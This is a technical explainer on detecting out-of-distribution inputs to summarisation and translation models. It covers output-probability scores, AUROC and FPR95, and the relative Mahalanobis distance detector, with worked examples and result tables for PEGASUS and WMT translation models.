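# Lightweight out-of-distribution detection for summarisation and translation models

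## Text generators, unfamiliar inputs and how a detector is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ markedly from a machine-learning model's training data. This matters for models that write summaries or translations because nothing in their design stops them from answering a strange input. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) often saw a summariser trained on BBC news condense CNN articles to "All images are copyrighted". In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) gave Catalan sentences to a model that translates Spanish into English. It returned "Bon any nou!" (happy new year) unchanged, and it turned "Aquell que menteix, robarà" (he that will lie, will steal) into "The one who's mindless, he'll steal". A reader without Catalan can see that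 the greeting is untranslated, but has no reason to doubt the proverb, because it comes out as passable English.

A detector computes one number for each input, the OOD score, and flags the input when the score exceeds a threshold. From here on, a higher score means the input is more likely to be OOD, although some papers use the opposite sign.

### From input text to output text

The main tests of these detectors use the encoder-decoder Transformer, a neural network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. In translation, an encoder turns the source sentence into an intermediate state, and a decoder turns that state into a sentence in the other language (*Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*, 2026).

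Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). The encoder is a stack of identical layers. In each layer, an attention step uses learned weights to mix information from all the input's tokens into each token's vector, so "bank" gets a different vector near "river" than near "loan". A small network then transforms each vector separately. The last layer outputs the encoder's hidden states, $h_1,\dots,h_L$, one vector for each of the $L$ input tokens. Each vector holds 512 numbers in the base version of the original Transformer.

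The decoder produces the output one token at a time. Step $t$ runs as follows:

1. The decoder takes in the tokens generated so far, written $y_{<t}$.
2. Attention layers combine the vectors of these tokens with each other and, through what Vaswani and colleagues call encoder-decoder attention, with the encoder's hidden states. The source text enters the output by this route.
3. The last layer yields a decoder hidden state, $g_t$.
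4. A linear map converts $g_t$ into one raw number, a logit $f_t(v)$, for every token $v$ in the vocabulary $V$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1: $p(v\mid y_{<t},x)=e^{f_t(v)}/\sum_{u\in V}e^{f_t(u)}$.
5. A decoding rule picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, while beam search carries several partial outputs along and keeps the best. The chosen token joins the output, and the loop repeats until the decoder produces an end marker.

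The probability of a whole output $y$ of $T$ tokens, given the input $x$, is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

A model of this kind, which generates text token by token given an input text, is a conditional language model.

A detector can use the encoder hidden states, the decoder hidden states or the next-token probabilities. The encoder states are available after a single pass over the input, before the model generates anything, so a detector that uses them can prevent a bad output from being generated. The decoder states and probabilities become available only as the model generates the output. Researchers often average the hidden states over a text to get one vector for the whole text. The literature uses "embedding" both for this average and for the vector of a single token.

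The choice also depends on what the operator can access. Reading hidden states requires access to the model's internals. Darrin and colleagues point out that companies tend to release text generators behind an interface, which rules out most detectors that need those internals, and their own method uses only the output probabilities. That method would not work either if the interface returned only finished text.

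The experiments repeatedly use the summariser PEGASUS (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019). Its large version has 16 encoder layers, 16 decoder layers, hidden states of 1,024 numbers and 568 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues pre-trained PEGASUS by removing important sentences from web pages and news articles and training the model to generate them from the remaining text. Ren and colleagues then fine-tuned it on XSum, a collection of about 227,000 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. For translation, they trained a base-size Transformer on English-French sentence pairs from WMT15, the 2015 edition of an annual translation contest.

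### What counts as out of distribution

Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, give a formal definition. If $p_{\text{ID}}(x)$ is the probability density from which the training inputs come, an input is OOD when it belongs to the set

$$\{x : p_{\text{ID}}(x)<\epsilon\}$$

for some small threshold $\epsilon$. The trouble is that nobody can evaluate $p_{\text{ID}}$ for news articles. Experimenters fall back on the source of the text. In-domain data come from the same source as the data used for training or fine-tuning, and an OOD input comes from a different one. This is easy to apply but it does not quite match the formal definition. A CNN report on a British election may be a perfectly probable BBC article, and the benchmark will still count it as OOD and mark a detector down for passing it.

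Ren and colleagues sort their OOD sets for summarisation by distance from XSum, the in-domain data. The near-shift sets, which resemble XSum, are CNN/DailyMail, with articles from those two publishers, and Newsroom, with articles from 38 news publications. The far-shift sets contain other kinds of text, such as the Reddit stories of Reddit TIFU or the chat dialogues of SAMSum. This sorting works less well for translation, where the units are single sentences and the datasets differ less from each other, and Darrin and colleagues use other categories there. A domain shift keeps the language but changes the subject (medical or parliamentary text instead of everyday sentences), while a language shift replaces the source language with a related one, as in the Catalan examples.

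Work on text classifiers uses another division. In *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) separate semantic shift, where an input belongs to a class absent from training, from non-semantic shift, where only the domain or style changes. Most of the methods they review target semantic shift. This distinction is hard to apply to a summariser, which has no set of classes.

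An OOD input is also different from an input that leads to a bad output. Hofmann and colleagues contrast OOD detection with hallucination detection, much of which is meant to identify prompts that a model is unlikely to answer truthfully. A summariser trained on BBC articles may handle many CNN articles well, and it may invent facts when summarising a BBC article.

The detectors considered here are post-hoc, meaning they attach to a finished generator without changing its weights. Darrin and colleagues call such methods "plug-in" and contrast them with training-aware methods, which alter the training of the model itself. Post-hoc detectors can still involve some fitting. For instance, Hofmann and colleagues train a set of small weight vectors on top of a frozen Transformer.

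The detectors are also lightweight, meaning that they require little more computation than one normal run of the generator. Ensembles, which measure the disagreement among $N$ separately trained models, and methods that run one model $N$ times with random variations are not lightweight, because they require about $N$ times the computation of a single run. Darrin and colleagues timed a lightweight detector based on the distance between an input's embedding and the training average at about 3 milliseconds in use, after 40 seconds of preparation.

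Most earlier work on OOD detection concerns classifiers, and several of its methods do not carry over to text generation. A standard detector for classifiers fits a separate statistical distribution to the embeddings of each class and checks whether a new input lies far from all of them. Darrin and colleagues regard this class-by-class treatment as key to good results in classification but seemingly impossible in generation, where the only candidates for classes are the tokens.

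A text generator chooses each token from a large vocabulary. Vaswani and colleagues used vocabularies of 32,000 and about 37,000 tokens, and the large PEGASUS model has 96,000. Darrin and colleagues say the number of options at each step is two orders of magnitude higher than in the usual classification task. The number of possible outputs is far larger still. A 20-token summary from a 96,000-token vocabulary is one of roughly $10^{100}$ sequences, nearly all of them useless. It is unclear how a score designed for ten or a hundred classes should behave with so many possible outputs.

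Errors also carry forward. Each generated token becomes part of the input for the next step, so a model that generates a wrong name conditions every later token on it. Even if errors were independent and affected only 1% of tokens, a 50-token output would be free of errors only about 60% of the time ($0.99^{50}\approx 0.61$). A model that has already made mistakes on an unfamiliar input can do much worse, because it conditions later tokens on those mistakes.

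### Scores from the output probabilities

The simplest detectors treat generation as a sequence of classifications, compute a classifier's OOD score at each step and average the scores over the output. Darrin and colleagues call this the most naive approach. They also tried taking the minimum, maximum and standard deviation over the steps, but found no interesting results.

Perplexity measures how improbable the output is under the model that generated it:

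$$\text{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)\Big)$$

If a two-token output has next-token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, their product is 0.0625 and the perplexity is $0.0625^{-1/2}=4$, the same as if each token had been chosen from four equally likely options. Papers often drop the exponential and report the average negative log-probability, which ranks inputs in the same order. Darrin and colleagues call their version the likelihood score.

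The maximum softmax probability comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, a work that also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). For a classifier it is the probability of the top class. For a generator it becomes the average probability of the top next token, with a minus sign so that low confidence gives a high score:

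$$s_{\text{max}}(x)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_{v\in V}p(v\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Ren and colleagues write the formula with the probability of the generated token. This equals the top token's probability under greedy decoding but can be lower under beam search, since the winning sequence need not contain the top token at every step.

Token entropy takes in the whole distribution at each step:

$$s_{\text{ent}}(x)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v\in V}p(v\mid y_{<t},x)\log p(v\mid y_{<t},x)$$

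For a vocabulary of four tokens, the distributions (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) have the same top probability, so the maximum softmax probability cannot distinguish them. Their entropies, using natural logarithms, are 1.19 and 1.33.

The energy score goes back one stage, to the logits:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x)=-\frac{\tau}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\sum_{v\in V}e^{f_t(v)/\tau}$$

Here $\tau$ is a temperature, which Ren and colleagues set to 1. The inner sum is the softmax denominator, so energy reflects the total size of the logits but, as Darrin and colleagues object, ignores how that total is spread over the tokens. An operator who receives only probabilities cannot compute this score, because different logits can produce the same probabilities. For example, logits of (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) produce identical probabilities but have energies of −2.41 and −12.41.

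### AUROC and FPR95

To compare detectors, researchers run them on a mixture of in-domain and OOD inputs and ask how well the scores separate the two groups. The usual summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of OOD inputs that a detector flags against the share of in-domain inputs that it flags by mistake, for every possible threshold. The area under it has a simpler meaning:

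$$\text{AUROC}=P\big(s(x_{\text{OOD}})>s(x_{\text{in}})\big)$$

It is the chance that a randomly drawn OOD input scores higher than a randomly drawn in-domain one, with ties counted as half. (The appendix to *RAINPROOF* prints the inequality the other way round, evidently a slip, since its scores also rise with strangeness.)

Suppose three in-domain inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and two OOD inputs score 3 and 5. This gives $3\times 2=6$ pairs of one in-domain and one OOD input. The OOD input with score 5 scores higher than all three in-domain inputs, and the one with score 3 scores higher than two of them. The OOD input therefore has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is $5/6\approx 0.83$.

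A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5, which does occur in practice, means that the score tends to rank OOD inputs as more familiar than in-domain ones. The table gives the AUROC of perplexity in the 2022 experiments of Ren and colleagues and in the 2026 re-test by Hofmann and colleagues. Both used PEGASUS fine-tuned on XSum for summarisation and a base-size Transformer trained on WMT15 English-French for translation.

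| OOD test set | Task | Ren and colleagues, 2022 | Hofmann and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | summarisation | 0.424 | 0.417 |
| Newsroom | summarisation | 0.665 | 0.529 |
| Reddit TIFU | summarisation | 0.909 | 0.826 |
| SAMSum | summarisation | 0.851 | 0.779 |
| Law | translation | 0.392 | 0.451 |
| Medical | translation | 0.363 | 0.731 |
| IT | translation | 0.343 | 0.913 |
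| Subtitles | translation | 0.359 | 0.913 |
| Koran | translation | 0.657 | 0.718 |

In both experiments, perplexity does slightly worse than chance on CNN/DailyMail. Reversing the sign of the perplexity score would raise the CNN/DailyMail result from 0.424 to 0.576, but it would also lower the Reddit TIFU result from 0.909 to 0.091. An operator who does not know in advance which kind of unfamiliar input will arrive therefore cannot choose the sign. Entropy did better in the 2026 summarisation tests, with 0.598 on CNN/DailyMail and an average of 0.793 over the four datasets, compared with an average of 0.638 for perplexity.

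The translation results are harder to interpret. In 2022, perplexity tended to rate IT texts and subtitles as more familiar than in-domain text, but in 2026 it detected them well. Ren and colleagues trained their translation model for 2 million steps, while Hofmann and colleagues trained theirs for 100,000 with a different optimiser, which may account for some of the gap. Hofmann and colleagues attribute their good translation results to the task. A source sentence leaves little freedom in wording, whereas an article has many acceptable summaries, so a summariser's probabilities spread out even on familiar input. That explanation fits the 2026 results but not the 2022 ones, where perplexity did worse on translation than on summarisation. It is safer to conclude that a score based on output probabilities needs testing on the particular model it will be used with.

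AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a working system has to use one. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, measures performance at the threshold where the detector correctly classifies 95% of the positive class. Papers differ on which class they treat as positive. Hofmann and colleagues, like Lang and colleagues, accept 95% of in-domain inputs and report the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted. Darrin and colleagues catch 95% of OOD inputs and report the share of in-domain inputs wrongly flagged.

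The choice of positive class can change FPR95 even when the detector and data stay the same, as the five scores from the hand-worked case show. With so few inputs, 95% of either class means all of it. To accept every in-domain input, the threshold must be 4, so the OOD input with score 3 is also accepted and FPR95 is 1/2. To catch every OOD input, the threshold must be just below 3, so the in-domain input with score 4 is wrongly flagged and FPR95 is 1/3. FPR95 figures from papers with opposite conventions are therefore not comparable. AUROC is the same whichever class counts as positive, provided the sign of the score changes with it.

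A detector can also have a decent AUROC but a poor FPR95, because AUROC doesn't measure errors at the threshold in use. In the 2026 tests, a detector based on averaged encoder states reached an AUROC of 0.864 on Newsroom articles, but 64% of those articles passed as in-domain at the 95% setting. A deployed system can use a setting other than 95%. Darrin and colleagues, who assume that no OOD examples are available for tuning, choose a threshold that accepts at least 80% of in-domain data.

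### Measures of output quality

Some experiments go on to ask whether the flagged inputs are the ones with bad outputs, and for that they need a measure of quality. Five measures recur:

- ROUGE counts the words or word sequences that a generated summary shares with a human-written one; ROUGE-1 counts single words.
- BLEU does a similar count for translations, on a scale from 0 to 100, based on how many of the output's word sequences also occur in a human reference translation.
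- BLEURT is a neural network that rates a text against a human reference. In the translation tests its scores run from 0 to 1, and such metrics agree with human judges much better than word counts do.
- COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. Some versions need no reference translation, so they can estimate quality while a system is in use.
- Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, measures how far two rankings agree, for instance a detector's score and a human rating. It is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of all pairs. Full agreement gives 1, complete reversal gives −1, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0.

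## Distance to the training data: the relative Mahalanobis detector

Because perplexity proved unreliable, Ren and colleagues used hidden states instead. Their detector measures how far a text's averaged hidden states lie from those of the training data, and subtracts their distance to a broad sample of web text. This relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) leaves the generator unchanged and adds very little computation. In the 2022 tests, it beat perplexity by a wide margin on every dataset except one, a set of legal translations.

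### From hidden states to a distance

The detector first reduces each text to a single vector. The input embedding $z$ is the average of the encoder's last-layer hidden states over the $L$ input tokens. The output embedding $w$ is the average of the decoder's last-layer hidden states over the $T$ output tokens:

$$z=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}h_i\qquad\qquad w=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t$$

Both vectors have the same dimension as a single hidden state, so texts of any length can be compared, though averaging can hide a few unusual tokens in a long text.

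The next step fits a Gaussian distribution to the embeddings of the in-domain training data. The fit consists of their mean $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the embeddings vary in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance (MD) of a new embedding is then

$$\text{MD}(z;\mu,\Sigma)=(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

If the coordinates vary independently, the distance is the sum of the squared deviations from the mean, each divided by the variance of its coordinate. A deviation of 2 adds 4 to the distance where the variance is 1, and 16 where the variance is 0.25. Deviations therefore count most in directions where the training data vary least. When the coordinates are correlated, the same holds after rotating the axes.

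The negative log-density of a Gaussian is half the MD plus a constant, so flagging texts with a large MD is equivalent to flagging texts with a low estimated density. This matches the formal definition of an OOD input, except that the density here is over the averaged embeddings.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the Gaussian fits the embeddings. Darrin and colleagues plotted the encoder embeddings of translation models and found several separate clusters, which a single mean can describe badly. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that image classifiers violate the Gaussian assumption in another way, because the lengths of their embedding vectors vary strongly. Rescaling every vector to length 1 improved Mahalanobis detection across the 44 models they tested. Ren and colleagues did not rescale the embeddings for their scores.

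### Why plain distance misses similar inputs

In classification, the usual Mahalanobis detector fits one Gaussian per class. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) applied this method to text classifiers and also described a version for unlabelled data, which measures the distance to the centre of all in-domain data. Only the version for unlabelled data carries over to summarisers.

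These detectors work well on inputs that look nothing like the training data and often fail on similar ones. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, looked for the cause in a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The OOD images came from CIFAR-10, a similar set with other classes. They split the MD into contributions from separate directions:

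$$\text{MD}(z)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\ell_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the deviation from the mean along direction $j$, and $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the training data along it. In the 120 directions with the largest variance, the CIFAR-10 images were clearly farther from the mean than the CIFAR-100 images. In all the other directions, the two sets were about equally far from the mean, and summing their terms obscured the difference. The AUROC was 0.75.

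A simulation in the same work illustrates the effect with 1,024-dimensional data, where every dimension has a standard deviation of 0.25. Two in-domain classes have means of −1 and 1 in the first dimension, the OOD points have means of −3 and 3, and the other 1,023 dimensions are noise with the same distribution for all points. An average OOD point lies 2 units, or eight standard deviations, from the nearest class, which adds $8^2=64$ to its MD. This would be easy to detect in the first dimension alone, but the noise dimensions add about 1,023 to every point's MD, and this sum varies with a standard deviation of about 45. The difference of 64 is not much larger than the random variation between two points, and the AUROC was only 0.83.

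To remove the noise, Ren, Fort and colleagues fitted one more Gaussian to all the training data, ignoring the class labels, and subtracted the distance to it from the distance to each class. In the 1,023 noise dimensions the class Gaussians and the pooled one are nearly identical, so those terms cancel. In the first dimension the pooled data have a mean of 0 and a variance of about 1.06, so an OOD point at 3 has a pooled distance of $9/1.06\approx 8.5$, against 64 from the nearest class. The difference stays large, and the AUROC rose to 1 in this example and to 0.81 on the photographs.

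The subtraction does not always help. With BERT, a pre-trained language model, RMD raised the AUROC on CLINC, a test of recognising what a user wants, from 0.755 to 0.920 before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the in-domain classes, plain MD reached 0.979 and RMD 0.976. The conjectured explanation is that fine-tuning on labels removes most of the uninformative directions. But on bacterial DNA, RMD still led after fine-tuning, by 0.720 to 0.559. Plain MD was also unstable on this data. In a smaller network trained on it from scratch, MD's AUROC peaked at 0.66 early in training and fell to 0.53 while the classifier's accuracy was still rising.

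### The version for text generators

This recipe breaks down without classes. If the in-domain data have only one Gaussian, the pooled Gaussian is the same one, and the difference is zero for every input. Ren and colleagues therefore took the second Gaussian from elsewhere, fitting it to background data meant to stand for text in general. For summarisation they used C4, a large crawl of English web pages, and for translation ParaCrawl, a collection of English-French sentence pairs from the web. The two scores are

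$$\text{RMD}_{\text{input}}(z)=\text{MD}(z;\mu^z,\Sigma^z)-\text{MD}(z;\mu_0^z,\Sigma_0^z)$$

$$\text{RMD}_{\text{output}}(w)=\text{MD}(w;\mu^w,\Sigma^w)-\text{MD}(w;\mu_\delta^w,\Sigma_\delta^w)$$

where the subscripts $0$ and $\delta$ mark the background Gaussians. Preparation takes four fits:

1. Run the encoder over in-domain inputs, average the hidden states of each text, and compute $\mu^z$ and $\Sigma^z$.
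2. Do the same with background inputs to get $\mu_0^z$ and $\Sigma_0^z$.
3. Feed the human-written outputs of the in-domain data through the decoder, average its states, and compute $\mu^w$ and $\Sigma^w$.
4. Let the generator write its own outputs for the background inputs, and compute $\mu_\delta^w$ and $\Sigma_\delta^w$ from the decoder states.

Ren and colleagues give two reasons for using the generator's own outputs in step 4. First, web pages have no reference summaries, so using human-written outputs would restrict the background to annotated data. Second, the generator is likely to write badly on unfamiliar pages, so the background Gaussian will include its repetitions and irrelevant sentences. A bad summary of a new text will then lie relatively close to these outputs and far from the human-written references.

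The in-domain Gaussian describes human writing, but in use the detector scores only generated outputs, so even a good summary of a BBC article may lie some way from the Gaussian. A shift common to all generated outputs does not lower AUROC, which compares them only with each other, but it does affect where the threshold should be.

RMD adds little computation. For 1,024-number embeddings, each distance takes about a million multiplications per text, whereas PEGASUS needs hundreds of millions for every token. Storing the four covariance matrices takes about 17 megabytes. The amount of data required is more of a constraint, since the formula uses the inverse of each matrix. Hofmann and colleagues could not compute RMD for PEGASUS with fewer than 1,024 background examples, because the background covariance matrix then has no inverse. Unlike perplexity and plain MD, RMD also uses a large sample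 of text from outside the training domain, and part of its advantage over them may come from this extra data.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that embeddings have only two coordinates, which vary independently. The in-domain Gaussian has mean (0, 0) and variances 1 and 0.25. The background Gaussian has mean (3, 0) and variances 9 and 0.25. The first coordinate could stand for a feature that distinguishes BBC news from the rest of the web, and the second for one that varies the same way in all text.

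| Point | Distance to in-domain data | Distance to background data | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = (0, 1.5) | $0/1+2.25/0.25=9$ | $9/9+2.25/0.25=10$ | −1 |
| Q = (2.5, 0) | $6.25/1+0=6.25$ | $0.25/9+0\approx 0.03$ | 6.22 |
| R = (1.2, 0) | $1.44/1+0=1.44$ | $3.24/9+0=0.36$ | 1.08 |

P has the largest plain MD of the three, but it is unusual only in the second coordinate, where it would be just as unusual among web pages. That coordinate therefore adds 9 to both distances, and the 9s cancel in RMD. Q lies well away from the in-domain data and almost in the middle of the background data, so RMD reverses the ranking and puts Q far above P.

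The cancellation can also hide outliers. The point (0, 15) has an in-domain MD of 900, yet its RMD is still −1. Real covariance matrices differ enough that such exact cancellation is unlikely, but an input that is extremely odd by both standards, such as a page of corrupted characters, could still get an unremarkable RMD. Keeping plain MD as a second check takes no extra computation, since calculating RMD already requires it.

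Point R bears on the choice of threshold. Ren and colleagues describe a negative RMD as a sign of a relatively in-domain text and a positive one as a sign of an OOD text, which would make zero the natural cut-off. R has a positive RMD, but its density is higher under the in-domain Gaussian. The densities also depend on how widely each Gaussian spreads, which the determinants $|\Sigma|$ of the covariance matrices measure and RMD leaves out:

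$$2\log\frac{p_0(z)}{p_{\text{in}}(z)}=\text{RMD}(z)+\log|\Sigma_{\text{in}}|-\log|\Sigma_0|$$

The determinants are 0.25 and 2.25, so the correction is $\log 0.25-\log 2.25\approx -2.20$. For R the right-hand side is $1.08-2.20=-1.12$, so the in-domain density is about 1.7 times the background density.

In this example, a threshold of zero would flag 29% of in-domain points, and a threshold of 2.20, where the two densities are equal, would flag 7%. The missing term is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect the ranking or the AUROC. An operator is better off setting the threshold from the scores of in-domain texts that were not used to fit the detector.

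### A logistic classifier on the same embeddings

A classifier can learn directly to tell embeddings of in-domain texts from those of background texts. Ren and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum $g(z)=\beta^\top z+\beta_0$ and converts it into a probability that the text belongs to the background. They used the logit $g(z)$, rather than the probability, as the OOD score and called the method "binary logits". They trained separate classifiers on the input and output embeddings.

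The classifier and RMD are close relatives. If both groups really are Gaussian and equally large, Bayes' rule gives the logit as half the RMD plus a constant. If the two covariance matrices are also equal, the squared terms in the two distances cancel and leave

$$\text{RMD}(z)=2(\mu_0-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}z+\text{constant}$$

This is a weighted sum of the coordinates, like $g(z)$. With enough data, the logistic regression learns the same weights up to a factor of 2, so both methods rank texts identically.

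When the covariances differ, RMD's boundary is curved, and no weighted sum can reproduce it. In the worked example, the point (−6, 0) lies six standard deviations from the in-domain mean, on the side away from the background data. Its RMD is $36-9=27$, which clearly flags it as OOD. A linear score that increases towards the background mean at (3, 0) must decrease in the other direction, so it rates this point as more in-domain than the in-domain mean. The classifier therefore depends more than RMD does on the background data lying in the same direction as the OOD inputs it will receive.

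### Results on summarisation

For the summarisation test, Ren and colleagues fitted the in-domain Gaussian to 10,000 examples from XSum and the background Gaussian to 10,000 from C4. They tested the detector on the four OOD sets already described and on ForumSum, a set of online forum conversations that its creators have since retracted.

They confirmed the division into near and far shift by counting the word sequences that each test set shares with the XSum training data. On a combined measure for sequences of one to four words, the XSum test articles scored 7.3, CNN/DailyMail 6.2 and Newsroom 5.3, while Reddit TIFU scored 2.8, ForumSum 2.7 and SAMSum 1.2.

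The table gives the AUROC of their detectors and of several alternatives.

| Score | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom | Reddit TIFU | ForumSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From the input embedding* | | | | | |
| Logistic classifier | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| RMD | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| MD | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.887 | 0.743 | 0.944 | 0.961 | 0.955 |
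| *From the output text or its probabilities* | | | | | |
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.343 | 0.616 | 0.877 | 0.715 | 0.826 |
| Energy | 0.460 | 0.592 | 0.960 | 0.899 | 0.981 |
| Dropout, 10 passes | 0.497 | 0.774 | 0.976 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Factual consistency | 0.440 | 0.469 | 0.709 | 0.638 | 0.743 |
| *From the output embedding* | | | | | |
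| Logistic classifier | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| RMD | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| MD | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.860 | 0.791 | 0.948 | 0.926 | 0.968 |

Chat dialogues and Reddit stories are easy to detect. Every score based on embeddings exceeds 0.92 on the three far-shift sets, and even the energy score does well on two of them. The methods differ more on news from other publishers. On CNN/DailyMail, no score based on output probabilities beats chance. This includes the dropout method, which generates ten outputs with random parts of the network switched off and averages their perplexities. Doubling the passes from five to ten improved its result by only 0.001.

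The factual-consistency score comes from a separate model that predicts whether the article supports the summary. The score does no better on news, but it was not designed to detect unfamiliar text.

The nearest-neighbour method does not assume that the embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution. It rescales them to length 1 and uses the distance to the 1,000th nearest training example as the score. Ren and colleagues conclude that it is not as good as MD or RMD. This is true for the output embeddings, but with the input embeddings on CNN/DailyMail, nearest neighbours reached 0.887, ahead of RMD at 0.828 and MD at 0.651. They used a neighbour count recommended by earlier work on images and did not tune it, so tuning might improve the results.

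Subtracting the background distance helped the input embeddings most, adding 0.177 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.131 on Newsroom. It helped although PEGASUS had been fine-tuned, and fine-tuning had made the subtraction nearly useless for several classifiers in the 2021 experiments. Fine-tuning a summariser evidently leaves more uninformative variation in the encoder than fine-tuning a classifier does.

With output embeddings, RMD improved on plain MD by only 0.014 on CNN/DailyMail, because MD already reached 0.944. That MD result may not be robust. When Hofmann and colleagues repeated the test in 2026, output MD scored only 0.627, while output RMD scored 0.934.

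The logistic classifier has the highest AUROC, reaching 0.997 on CNN/DailyMail from the input alone. It is less useful for judging how unusual a text is, because its scores for near-shift and far-shift texts largely overlap, whereas RMD places the news articles between XSum and the dialogues. Ren and colleagues preferred to combine RMD with perplexity when deciding which outputs to show, since a summary of a CNN article is often good enough to keep.

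RMD can also help locate the out-of-distribution part of a document. Ren and colleagues scored an article with and without each sentence and attributed the difference to that sentence. In a Newsroom article with tweets and emojis mixed into the text, the tweets got positive scores and the main text negative ones. *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Models by Detecting and Removing Input Noise* (2022) developed this use further, again with 10,000 examples per Gaussian. The leave-one-out procedure needs an extra encoder run for every sentence, so it is better suited to inspecting flagged documents than to routine screening.

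### "All images are copyrighted"

PEGASUS summarised some CNN/DailyMail articles with only the stock sentence "All images are copyrighted", which is the clearest example of what these detectors should catch. One such article reports that a man fled from the police in Kansas City by jumping into a creek in his underwear, and another is about a man in Dorset who found a skull-shaped crisp. Human raters gave both summaries the lowest mark, 1 out of 5. Ren and colleagues ranked the CNN/DailyMail outputs by a combination of output RMD and perplexity, which placed both summaries among the three with the worst predicted quality.

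The sentence may come from the training data. XSum uses the opening sentence of each BBC article as its summary. *What is this Article about?* (2019), a later article by XSum's creators, describes these sentences as professionally written and easy to identify in the web page's code. *XL-Sum* (2021), which collects BBC articles in many languages, reports that the first line of many articles instead gives information about the page, such as the author or the date of the last change. A copyright notice could have entered the XSum summaries in the same way, although neither work mentions this sentence.

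Summarisers also repeat phrases that are rare in or absent from their training data. *Self-Repetition in Abstractive Neural Summarizers* (2022) describes a model trained on scientific papers and then applied to CNN/DailyMail. It wrote "this paper reports the results of an investigation" in 143 of 11,490 news summaries, though the phrase occurs in only two of about 203,000 training inputs. A model trained on XSum repeated a passage about Farai Sevenzo in 16 summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. The passage does not occur in the XSum training data, and the name does not occur in the CNN data.

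An output detector is well suited to catching failures of this kind. A stock sentence can be highly probable under the generator and so have low perplexity, which may partly explain why perplexity ranks CNN/DailyMail as more familiar than XSum. But its embedding should lie far from those of ordinary one-sentence news summaries. If PEGASUS also produces stock sentences when it summarises web pages, their embeddings help fit the background Gaussian, which raises the RMD further.

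### Results on translation and the law set

For translation, Ren and colleagues fitted each in-domain Gaussian to 100,000 sentence pairs from WMT15 and each background Gaussian to 100,000 pairs from ParaCrawl. Of their nine OOD test sets, three contain news or discussions of news from the WMT contests, five contain specialised text from the OPUS collection, and one, MTNT, contains informal comments from Reddit.

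The table lists the test sets by their overlap with the training data. This measure combines the shares of a test set's distinct one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in a sample of the training data. The BLEU column gives translation quality, and the other columns give AUROC.

| Test set | Overlap (%) | BLEU | Input MD | Input RMD | Input classifier | Output MD | Output RMD | Output classifier |
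|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain holdout | 8.3 | 41.8 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Law | 7.7 | 53.8 | 0.511 | 0.389 | 0.485 | 0.482 | 0.355 | 0.507 |
| News discussions 2015, dev | 5.1 | 30.9 | 0.671 | 0.866 | 0.904 | 0.733 | 0.858 | 0.860 |
| News 2014 | 4.9 | 39.8 | 0.534 | 0.798 | 0.864 | 0.609 | 0.786 | 0.822 |
| News discussions 2015, test | 4.6 | 37.9 | 0.670 | 0.863 | 0.904 | 0.739 | 0.861 | 0.865 |
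| Medical | 4.3 | 34.2 | 0.704 | 0.840 | 0.813 | 0.784 | 0.845 | 0.783 |
| IT | 4.0 | 28.3 | 0.828 | 0.959 | 0.928 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.890 |
| Koran | 2.8 | 12.9 | 0.737 | 0.957 | 0.963 | 0.838 | 0.939 | 0.942 |
| Subtitles | 2.8 | 22.8 | 0.900 | 0.969 | 0.950 | 0.935 | 0.959 | 0.910 |
| MTNT | 2.5 | 32.0 | 0.668 | 0.943 | 0.963 | 0.794 | 0.922 | 0.931 |

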